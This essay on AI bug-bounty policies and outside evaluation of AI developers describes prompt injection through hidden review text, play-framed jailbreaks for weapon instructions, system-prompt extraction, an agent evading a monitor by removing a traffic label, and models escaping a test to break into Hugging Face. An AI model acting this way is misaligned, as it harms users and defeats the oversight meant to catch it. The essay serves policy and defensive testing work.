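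- Hidden text in a hotel review makes a guest's AI agent send her passport number to a stranger.
- The chatbot explains how to make a biological weapon if someone phrases the request as a scene from a play.
- The chatbot repeats the private instructions that the hotel group gave it.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would probably all pay for a report of the first problem in their own products. The second could kill people, but none of their public bounties normally pays for reports of it. Microsoft doesn't count the third as a flaw.

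### OpenAI's public bounty

OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on March 25. The program's three categories cover abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. An older bounty still covers those that do. Staff can move reports between the two programs, so a finder shouldn't lose a reward for choosing the wrong one.

- **Agentic risks.** The main example is text from an attacker that takes control of somebody's AI agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. This category also includes an OpenAI agent that performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, and other harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material.
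- **OpenAI's proprietary information.** This means model outputs that reveal company secrets related to reasoning, and flaws that expose other secrets.
- **Account and platform integrity.** Examples are getting around controls on automated use, faking the signals that make an account look trustworthy, and evading a ban.

The second and third categories mainly protect OpenAI, although bans also keep out people who have misused its models.

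Researchers who test agents through MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, must also comply with the terms of any third party involved. If a review site's terms forbid planting hidden text, the researcher would have to put the text on her own page.

OpenAI puts jailbreaks out of scope, but its examples are trivial, such as getting a model to be rude or to repeat something anyone could find with a search engine. A jailbreak that produces weapon instructions is much more serious and might qualify under a case-by-case clause. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the three categories if it creates a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

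The clause is poorly suited to the chatbot's weapon instructions, because most of the people they endanger are not users and there may be no single change that would stop the trick. The clause probably helps most with flaws that are easy to fix.

### Attacks that work less than half the time

OpenAI pays for a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least 50 percent of the time. Ordinary software usually responds the same way to the same input, but an AI model may not. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) explains that when an attack fails for triagers, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred attempts.

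If an attack works with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table shows how many attempts a triager needs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the attack work, and how many agents it would hijack out of 10,000 that read the text.

| How often the attack works | Attempts the triager needs | Agents hijacked out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
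| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |

A threshold of 50 percent saves triagers much work, but it excludes attacks that are still useful to a thief. Planting hidden text in a popular hotel's reviews takes almost no effort, so a thief would do it even if 99 in 100 agents ignored the text. Repeated attempts are also easier here than in most security work, because a script can make them.

Attacks with success rates near the threshold are hard to judge. Suppose a triager makes ten attempts and accepts the report if five or more succeed. An attack that works 40 percent of the time would still be accepted about 37 percent of the time, and one that works 60 percent of the time would be rejected about 17 percent of the time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a number of attempts, so a finder should record every attempt, including the failures.

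### Jailbreaks at Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google announced a reward program for its AI products in October 2025 (Kotsovinos and Flynn, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker slips into a model's input) and alignment issues are out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for attacks that steal sensitive data. The theft of the passport number would therefore probably qualify because it harmed the guest, even though a prompt injection caused it.

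Payment under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which offers up to $30,000 for flaws in the company's AI assistant, also depends on harm to other people. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or for "content-related issues" such as weapon instructions. A report must be of at least moderate severity to earn a bounty, and Microsoft doesn't assign severities to content issues in its classification of AI flaws, so they can't qualify however dangerous the answer is.

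Microsoft still accepts reports of harmful content through the same website, under the heading "AI derived harm". It treats some of these reports as in scope for investigation, including those containing biological weapons information that isn't readily available to the public. Microsoft therefore decides whether to investigate a report separately from whether to pay for it, as a good bounty program should.

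But Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. A researcher who traces a Copilot jailbreak to one of those models would then have to report it to a company whose public bounty excludes jailbreaks. To avoid being turned away by both companies, she could report the harmful answer to Microsoft and the underlying flaw to OpenAI.

Anthropic pays for jailbreaks, but only through a program that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets forbidden answers to many questions. The jailbreak must get past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters against harmful content, and reveal detailed information about biological threats. Anthropic (2026) moved ordinary security reports to a separate bounty in May.

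| Developer | Where a finder can report a jailbreak | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private program, for universal jailbreaks on biology | Up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI | Private program, for universal jailbreaks on biology | Up to $50,000 |
| Google | Feedback tools inside each product | None |
| Microsoft | Security website, as "AI derived harm" | Normally none |

HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor may protect someone who tests for jailbreaks at a company that has adopted it, but it doesn't oblige the company to pay her.

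### Google's case against paying for jailbreaks

In 2024, Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its bug bounty program. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is also difficult. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

The first reason applies to a rude answer but not to weapon instructions, because a weapon's victims aren't part of the chat. Microsoft's content categories cover harm to people outside the chat better, since they include violence and deception aimed at others.

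Duplicates are a problem for any program that pays only the first person to report a flaw. If one researcher gets weapon instructions by using a play and another by using a film script, it may be unclear whether they found one flaw or two. Anthropic faces the same problem because it pays only for "novel" jailbreaks. It alone decides which ones qualify, which is simple but gives researchers little basis for disputing a rejection.

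The third reason, that blocking one jailbreak may leave similar ones working, is the strongest. A company that blocks a jailbreak framed as a play may still be vulnerable to one framed as a film script, so it could pay for hundreds of jailbreaks without making its model much safer. Microsoft similarly excludes types of flaw that it is already trying to fix as a group. But this is a weaker reason to exclude universal jailbreaks, which are probably much rarer and show that a safeguard fails across a whole subject.

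Privacy makes these reports harder to check. Staff may need to know the exact model, its settings and the earlier conversation, which can contain personal information. Google said in 2024 that it would explore safe ways to collect such details. Microsoft asks finders to report the conversation's ID number. Privacy is a good reason to stop researchers from collecting other people's chats, but it is a weak reason to refuse reports about their own chats.

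Google also planned in 2024 to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to judge their impact and recognize duplicates. When it launched the new program a year later, it kept the exclusion but gave a different reason. It said a reward program wasn't "the right format" for content issues because the main goal was to encourage reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse. That reason describes the program's purpose but doesn't explain why the program couldn't also cover content issues.

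The number of reports may partly explain these limits. Google received just over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year, a manageable load, and acted on about one in six. Since then, AI-written reports have added to Google's work, as they did to curl's. Google's *Expanding Transparency* notes that its bounty programs now receive 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023 and that the average report is three times as long. Anyone with a chat window can look for jailbreaks, so offering to pay for all of them could easily bring in more reports than triagers can handle.

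### System prompts

The third problem on the hotel group's website concerns its system prompt, the instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. Microsoft's classification does not count extracting a system prompt by any method as a vulnerability. A researcher who reports such an extraction to Microsoft can therefore expect to hear that the product is working acceptably.

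The classification doesn't explain this rule, but there is a reasonable case for it. The system prompt is part of the model's input in every conversation, and users have often gotten models to repeat it. A company that puts a secret there has made a mistake that Microsoft can't fix. Treating every extraction as a flaw would also encourage companies to rely on system prompts to keep secrets, which they can't do reliably.

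A researcher could answer that companies put secrets in their prompts anyway. The hotel group's prompt might contain a discount code or the address of a supplier's server. It might also list the subjects the chatbot must refuse to discuss, which would help someone plan a jailbreak.

Microsoft has the better argument when the system prompt contains only ordinary instructions. If the prompt contains a working password, the exclusion could cause the same trouble as Zendesk's exclusion of email settings did. A researcher who finds one should report the password as the flaw and mention the system prompt only to explain where she found it. This approach has some support in Microsoft's rules, under which extracting another user's messages is a vulnerability.

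### Bounties with a set challenge

OpenAI's private biology bounty began with a short contest. Under the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), testers looked for one prompt that would make the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first to succeed would earn $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would earn $10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, limited testers to five biology questions and to Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app. A tester's prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Since July 27 it has covered only GPT-5.6, though OpenAI may change that.

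Applicants give OpenAI their name, affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the April contest, the agreement covered every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic also chooses the questions and requires a non-disclosure agreement. Its testers get free access to a model with the same classifiers as its most advanced public one, but they need Anthropic's permission to publish a jailbreak, even one it has fixed. Anthropic may keep and publish the testers' data indefinitely.

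Vetting and secrecy are easier to justify for this bounty than for almost any other. An open contest would invite strangers to extract information about biological weapons, and publishing the winning entry would show others how. Secrecy is harder to justify once a jailbreak has been fixed, although the same technique might still work on another company's model.

A set challenge gives every tester the same target, so the developer can compare testers fairly and grade their answers without asking them to invent new dangerous questions. A win is also strong evidence that the safeguard can fail. Anthropic uses its program to find out whether its monitoring detects the attacks, which would be difficult in an uncontrolled contest.

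But a jailbreak can be very dangerous without winning. Suppose one gets a useful answer to 80 percent of dangerous questions, and its success on one question doesn't affect the next. The chance that it answers all five is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

So it would miss the full prize about two times in three, or nine times in ten with ten questions. OpenAI may pay for partial success, but outsiders might not hear about it.

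Using fewer questions makes the challenge easier to win, but a win is then weaker evidence that the prompt works on other questions. If the five questions were a random sample of dangerous biology questions, a tester could be 95 percent confident that a prompt that got correct answers to all five would work on at least 55 percent of the rest. Ten correct answers would raise that figure to 74 percent. But the developer picks the questions, and a winner has usually tried many prompts before finding one that works, so the real figure could be considerably lower.

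A set of questions can't reveal a danger that the developer didn't think to include. OpenAI's current challenge concerns biology, so it isn't designed to find jailbreaks for chemical weapons. The April rules also excluded attacks that need a long conversation or work only in other OpenAI products. As with any bounty that draws few reports, a challenge that nobody wins is reassuring only if many people tried, and the announcements don't give the number of people who did.

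Ordinary bug bounties are becoming more open. Google said in 2024 that "we buy bugs, not silence", and from December 1, 2026, it will automatically publish new reports that earned $10,000 or more, after it has fixed the flaw. The announcement doesn't specify whether this policy includes the AI program. Even if it does, the policy wouldn't cover jailbreaks, because Google doesn't pay for them.

### Access for outside evaluators

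Developers also arrange for outside organizations to evaluate their models, but even a highly skilled evaluator may have little control over the evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taking part in an evaluation from having authority over its targets, methods, publication and future. In a 2025 exercise run by several governments' AI safety institutes, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

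A study of twelve African evaluation projects found that evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, money or model access it needed had at most partial independence. These projects had far fewer resources than the evaluators large AI developers usually work with, but the same problem can affect a wealthy evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its list of updates, but it still depends on developers to let it test models they haven't released.

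Most outside evaluations have tested a model over a remote connection shortly before its release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute. Some developers give evaluators versions without the usual safeguards, or models that otherwise only their own staff use. But a remote connection reveals little about how a developer supervises the AI agents that work inside the company.

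For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This statement helps readers who can't see the removed passages, and a penetration tester's summary letter could include a similar one.

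### METR at Anthropic and OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues describe the first two, which both took place in 2026. Anthropic hosted one as a trial. In the other, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out an investigation at OpenAI after its models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

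| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents | How the agents behaved during the break-in |
| Evaluators | One METR employee | METR and Redwood Research |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days, after an initial plan for two |
| Main limits | Covered only part of the monitoring | No questions to the model involved and no direct access to relevant infrastructure data |
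| Follow-up | Tentative plans only | Two extra visits, which OpenAI approved |

In three weeks, or about 15 tester-days, one person found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't know about. The hotel group bought more tester-days than that for its website. But METR didn't mention assessing how Anthropic's staff reviewed and escalated the alerts, and a monitor helps very little if nobody acts on its warnings. The result therefore can't be taken as a judgment on Anthropic's supervision of its agents as a whole.

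OpenAI's limits matter because evaluators who can't query a model can read records of what it did but can't change the instructions to see whether it would do the same thing again. The incident also produced so much material that the evaluators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They asked OpenAI how it had assembled their data and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Extra visits, which required OpenAI's agreement, helped them resolve some of these questions.

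Charnock and colleagues raise the fair concern that, for one-off assessments, a developer that decides when to invite evaluators may choose a time when it expects good results. The OpenAI investigation is a counterexample because it followed a serious and embarrassing failure, but OpenAI still decided what data the evaluators received.

Access has grown since then. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and published the results on October 22. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more embedded assessments, and Anthropic's has also promised "ongoing access". METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on automated research and on misaligned behavior when the stakes are high. Such reviews can cover the chosen sections thoroughly but reveal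 little about the rest of the report.

### Trade secrets, privacy and lawsuits

Evaluators in a developer's offices may see training methods that would be valuable to a competitor, or overhear unrelated conversations. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry about this, and about evaluators finding something embarrassing. Internal messages and records can also contain personal information. A court could order the developer or the evaluator to hand over what the evaluator wrote, as a court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

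Developers also have reason to worry about evaluators' own security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key that worked only for publicly available models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model could have been much worse.

Most of these concerns are better reasons to control what evaluators take away than to limit what they look at. A developer can lend them laptops, check their notes before they leave, and bar them from joining a competitor for a year. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under such a ban might be less of a risk than an employee who can leave for a competitor at once. Legal risk is harder to remove. The developer can limit it by agreeing beforehand how to handle a court order, but can't promise that a damaging finding will stay private.

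### What Illinois and the EU leave to the developer

Two sets of rules make outside scrutiny depend less on developers' goodwill. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter requires developers to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. But the Code binds only the companies that sign it, and the requirement, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, doesn't name the evaluators, so a developer can choose among those who qualify.

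Illinois' SB 315 requires large AI developers to write and publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Developers must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with that part of the law.

The wording of existing frameworks shows how much discretion this could leave developers. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks call for outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's calls for them "when available and feasible". A strict auditor could ask a developer why it considered a test inappropriate or infeasible, but a developer with a plausible answer might pass the audit even if no outsider had tested its models that year.

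## Scope rules for AI testing that security practice supports

An AI developer shouldn't be the only one to decide what outsiders test. Its models can fail in places the tests don't cover, it has a motive to steer testers away from weak spots, and people who rely on the results may mistake a narrow finding for a general one. The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Together they support sharing the decision with someone else, but not letting evaluators test whatever they like.

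### The case against the developer deciding alone

Some of the most useful findings so far came from areas that a narrow scope would have excluded. At Anthropic, METR found that the monitor for internal AI agents covered only traffic that another system had labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting removed the label, which let the agent's work bypass the monitor. Someone who tested only the monitor could easily have reported that it worked. Charnock and colleagues use this case to show that flaws can arise at the boundaries between systems.

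A scope can also leave out a model's training history. A model may learn during training to pursue a hidden goal while appearing to follow instructions, and then stop showing any sign of that goal. An evaluator who receives only the finished model would miss this. Behavior can also change substantially between versions of a model in training. In OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training.

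These cases don't show how many serious failures lie outside the usual scopes. When Microsoft and the US Defense Department widened their scopes, the newly covered systems produced only a small share of the reports. AI may be different, but nobody seems to have published a similar count for it.

The developer's motive is harder to judge, because the power to steer a test doesn't prove that anyone has used it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between developers and evaluators.

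OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations on November 16, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a critical commentary by the blogger thezvi. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

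Those researchers know OpenAI from the inside, though they have reason to be angry with it. The largest training run, where new kinds of misbehavior seem quite likely to appear, would be an odd choice for a company that mainly wanted to hide problems. Developers also have selfish reasons to want flaws found. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

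The motive for limiting scope is mixed. A developer that only wants to save its engineers' time may leave out the same systems as one with something to hide, so the argument for scope rules doesn't depend on developers acting in bad faith.

The claim about readers has the least direct evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test, but he was describing a limit of the results, which readers may already understand. Charnock and colleagues worry that merely announcing a review could create a false sense of security. That is plausible, and someone could test it by giving insurers two versions of the same summary letter and asking what each led them to believe. But a more exact letter takes so little effort that it's worth writing before anyone does the study.

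### Three objections

Developers reply that they know their own systems best, which is true. METR itself called the labeling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is a good reason for the developer to propose the scope and let evaluators question its engineers, but a weak reason for it to make the final decision. Outsiders may know more about some risks. For example, a biologist at another organization may know much better which questions about viruses are dangerous.

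Developers' own checks also have gaps. Anthropic reviews its training environments for any that might encourage a model to seek power. It hasn't measured how well the reviews work, and some bad environments got past them before training.

A second objection is that some tests are dangerous. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, answer that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". That goes too far, because Anthropic's models broke into real organizations during tests, and in August 2026 the press reported that a Meta model had compromised another company's systems in much the same way. But these were developers' own tests, so the danger isn't limited to tests by outsiders.

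Klyman and colleagues argue more persuasively that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway, and that a safe harbor protects only research that follows strict rules. Danger justifies placing conditions on a test, such as a closed network, vetted staff and a person who can stop it. The developer should offer a safer way to run a dangerous test before excluding it, as a client should with a fragile server.

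The objection about wasted time is right that evaluators' time is scarce, because only a small number of organizations can do this work. UK AISI summarizes advice from INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, that evaluators with limited time and computing power should first establish which decision the result will inform. But evaluators who are allowed to examine everything don't have to do so. A developer can give an evaluator access to any system and still agree with them to spend most of the time on three questions.

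### Where the comparison with security fails

A hotel group can count its hosts, but nobody can count a model's behaviors. "We tested 40 of 200" therefore has no equivalent for a model. An evaluator can draw a random sample from a defined set of requests, such as ordinary hotel bookings. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of them, the chance that it passes *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

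*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

A model that passes 300 tests in a row might still fail about 1 percent of the time. At a million such requests a day, that would be 10,000 failures. The 1 percent estimate applies only to requests like those in the sample, but an attacker will look for unusual ones.

Widening the scope also reduces precision more in AI testing than in security. Adding a host to a penetration test doesn't make the findings on the other hosts less certain. But Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system to several interacting agents introduces "a lot more sources of variance". An evaluator who tests the whole arrangement may get a more relevant but much less certain answer.

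Ownership is usually simpler in AI testing than in penetration testing. One developer usually owns the model, the training records and the monitoring, so it can seldom justify an exclusion on the grounds that a supplier hasn't consented. But this also means that only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. And when an AI agent uses other companies' websites, the developer's permission doesn't cover those sites.

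Some findings are hazardous in themselves. A report of a website flaw is mostly harmless once the owner has fixed it, but instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain what they wanted to learn and how they tested it, but withhold hazardous data and the details of jailbreaks. For example, an evaluator could publish how many biology questions it asked and how many got a useful answer, without printing any of them.

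The last difference is that flaws in AI systems can be harder to fix. At a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, argued that AI systems are probabilistic and that their harms are hard to fix because they are hard to trace to a mechanism. This is true of habits a model learned in training, since changing them may require more training, but less true of the software around the model. When METR found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, Anthropic fixed it in under 24 hours. A deadline for repairs should therefore depend on where the flaw is. Retraining also produces a different model, so the evaluator can't assume that earlier clean results still hold.

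Most of what security practice offers survives these differences, because it concerns who decides and who finds out. Six rules seem worth copying.

### Accept reports on anything, but limit what earns money

Zendesk's trouble began when a triager treated a rule about payment as a reason to close a report. An AI developer can avoid this mistake by reading reports of any kind of failure but paying only for the kinds it most wants to hear about. Klyman and colleagues wanted bounties to cover safety flaws as well as security flaws, and wanted "a kind of help-line" for reporting them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and colleagues, is about outside reporting of AI flaws.

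An open channel isn't much use to a researcher who loses her account for testing. Most AI research requires an account, because a model's answers aren't on the open web. A 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a technical safe harbor against account suspension as well as a legal one against lawsuits. This seems right, since a promise not to sue doesn't reopen a closed account. In 2024 several companies said they wouldn't change their policies until the government made them, but HackerOne's statement on AI research suggests that some have since changed them voluntarily.

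The main burden is triage, which overwhelmed curl, so the developer should require each report to open with the harm it shows. People could also abuse the protection by collecting weapon instructions and calling it research, so it should cover only those who report promptly and share the material with nobody else. The developer could cheat by accepting every report and reading none. It should publish how many reports it received and how many led to a change, which would make such cheating harder.

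### Log the exclusions and publish the log

European banks must give their regulator a reason for each critical function that a test leaves out. An AI developer could similarly list its models, its main internal systems and the dangers it recognizes, mark each one as tested or excluded, and give a reason for each exclusion. Charnock and colleagues recommend that when a developer denies access, it tell the evaluator why. Publishing the reasons would also help insurers and customers, who never meet the evaluator.

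Like a penetration tester's summary letter, the public log can describe untested systems in broad categories. Only the evaluator and whoever approves the scope would see the details. This keeps unreleased products secret from competitors.

One obvious way to game the log is to leave a system off the original list, though an evaluator with access to staff has some chance of noticing. Another is to give a reason so vague that it can't be wrong, such as "security concerns." A reason like "The evaluator can examine this system after the current training run ends in June" is much better, because everyone can check in July whether it was true.

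### Have someone else approve the scope

Another rule from European banking is that the scope should be approved before the test begins, because objections raised then don't require anyone to repeat work. It is less clear who should approve the scope of an AI evaluation.

A committee of the developer's board could review the scope quickly. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious unresolved findings to bodies such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could also review scopes. But the developers set up these bodies. A regulator would be more independent but, as with banks, might not notice what the scope leaves out.

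The EU may be moving toward a solution. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed draft rules that would let the European Commission examine model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the infrastructure that runs the model, and anything else the developer's own employees can access. An official with that access is much better placed to question a proposed scope. Customers might also be able to question it, especially if several large ones act together.

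A developer about to release a model won't want to wait for approval. The approver could have ten working days, after which the test starts and any unresolved dispute is recorded in the log. A developer might still choose a friendly approver or overwhelm a diligent one with documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard terms to stop companies from seeking out favorable auditors, and the same terms could cover approvers.

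### Reserve time for the evaluator's own choice

PTES adds 20 percent to a test's estimated time because something unexpected usually happens. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator could be free to spend a fifth of the days on any system or behavior that looks worrying.

Existing proposals and contracts give evaluators different amounts of freedom. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors adjust the scope as problems emerge and choose their own criteria. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, goes further in AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations (Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues, 2025). According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need autonomy over scope and methods under AEF-1. OpenAI's agreement with METR gives less freedom, because METR sets its own priorities only within one training run and the agreed access.

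Developers might accept a reserve of one-fifth as a compromise. It leaves less time for the planned questions, and the evaluator may find nothing. The developer could waste the reserve by delivering accounts late, forcing the evaluator to spend those days catching up. To prevent this, the contract can extend the test by a day for each day that promised access doesn't work. Evaluators could also misuse the reserve, such as by finishing an unrelated research paper, so they should publish a sentence explaining each choice.

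### Let the evaluator report refusals

FedRAMP's 2022 guidance allowed testers to record a provider's refusal to permit a required attack as a high-risk finding. AI evaluators need a similar right. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant requests for further information unless they have a specific reason not to, and that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work. The second standard is useful because if the developer's own risk team can read a record, sensitivity alone does not justify withholding it from a vetted evaluator in the same office.

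Some evaluators already follow some of these rules. Apollo Research, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, will publish a list of questions it couldn't assess. It needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence before it publishes anything based on a conversation with an employee, but it can report when OpenAI declines to confirm something. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, states in its public reports when it had too little access. Transluce, another of the four organizations at OpenAI, can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

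An evaluator who needs the developer's cooperation next year may hesitate to complain about refused requests. The report should therefore always list every request, including those the developer granted, so that the list doesn't look like an accusation. It should also date each request and reply, because a developer can avoid an outright refusal by replying after the test ends. An evaluator could make extravagant requests to embarrass the developer, but readers can judge those if the report gives the developer's reason next to each one.

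### Confine the conclusion to what was tested

A good summary letter from a penetration test gives the coverage, methods and dates. An AI evaluator's summary should also give the exact model version, its settings, and which safeguards were on. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* also asks evaluators to specify the contexts their results apply to.

Findings about AI also need an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when one no longer holds.

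Such a conclusion would be less useful to developers as advertising. They might quote only the flattering parts, which is one reason SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's. Evaluators can also abuse this rule by adding so many qualifications that no later disaster could prove them wrong. A conclusion should therefore include at least one number and the worst failure the evaluator found.

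### How the rules compare with other proposals

The table shows where four other sets of proposals differ from the six rules and from each other.

| Proposal | Who tests | Say over the scope | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, on safe harbor | Any researcher acting in good faith | The researcher chooses, within rules on conduct | Protection from lawsuits and account suspension |
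| Brundage and colleagues | Auditors with deep access to non-public information | Auditors can adjust it as problems emerge | Four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much the auditors took on trust |
| Charnock and colleagues | Evaluators with employee-like access | At least three areas of internal AI use, with further access by default | Continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter |
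| AI Evaluator Forum | Evaluators who meet its conditions | The evaluator has autonomy | Editorial control, and no payment that depends on the result |

The levels of assurance would complement the rule on conclusions. At the lowest of the four levels, which Brundage and colleagues call the peak of current practice, outsiders rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how. A reader who sees the lowest level on a report would know not to treat the report as a guarantee.

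Continuous assessment would make any single scope matter less, because an evaluator who stays can look later at what she missed. But it needs far more qualified people, and an evaluator who shares an office with the developer's staff for a year may start to see things their way. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluator's colleagues outside the company review her findings.

They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the assessment. It might persuade nervous developers to take part, but it would defeat much of the point of the assessment, and they leave it out of their recommendations. A developer that insists on one should at least have to publish the exclusion log and the list of refused requests.

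These proposals agree on much, including deep access and independence for evaluators. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of them share authors. Conrad Stosz chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and is an author of both AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*. Markus Anderljung, Stephen Casper and Anka Reuel worked on both *Frontier AI Auditing* and the paper on embedded assessments. Some of the other authors work for organizations that would get more business if developers adopted the proposals. Frontier Model Forum (2025), which speaks for the developers, is more cautious and describes outside assessments as something its member firms carry out "where appropriate".

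### A 30-day evaluation

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that handles hotel bookings, and a hotel group is deciding whether to give it access to guests' records. The developer hires an evaluator for 30 working days. That is twice as long as METR's visit to Anthropic and about as long as the six weeks Transluce will have at OpenAI.

They agree on three questions. Can hidden text in a review make the agent send a guest's data to a stranger? Does the agent stay within its permitted systems when it can't finish a task without leaving them? Does the developer's monitoring detect misbehavior? Before approving the scope, a committee of hotels that might buy the agent objects that the third question doesn't cover what happens after an alert. The developer agrees to add its staff's response to the scope.

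| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Checking accounts, network isolation and the exclusion log | 3 |
| Hidden-text attacks | 7 |
| Staying within permitted systems | 6 |
| Monitoring and staff response | 4 |
| Evaluator's own choice | 6 |
| Retesting after fixes | 2 |
| Writing the report, with a check by the developer for factual errors | 2 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The evaluator writes 600 hidden-text attacks in English and keeps 200 of them secret, much as SecureBio holds back some of its test tasks. At first, 24 attacks (4 percent) succeed, 16 from the 400 that the developer will see and 8 from the secret 200. The developer studies the 400 and adds a filter. In the retest, none of the 400 succeeds, but 5 of the 200 secret attacks still do.

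Without the secret attacks, the evaluator would have reported that the problem was completely fixed. The drop from eight to five could easily be luck, so there is little evidence that the filter stops anything except the texts the developer had already seen.

The agent stays within its permitted systems in all 600 runs of the second test. By the formula above, it might still leave those systems in up to 0.5 percent of similar tasks.

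The evaluator uses four of its six free days to try attacks in Portuguese, because the developer's tests were all in English. With the filter on, 9 of 100 attacks succeed. The evaluator spends the other two days following up on an engineer's remark and learns that alerts sent on a Saturday go unread until Monday.

The evaluator makes 14 requests for further access. The developer grants 13, one of them nine days late, and refuses the other. The published exclusion log looks like this:

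| Left out | Reason | What the evaluator did instead | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
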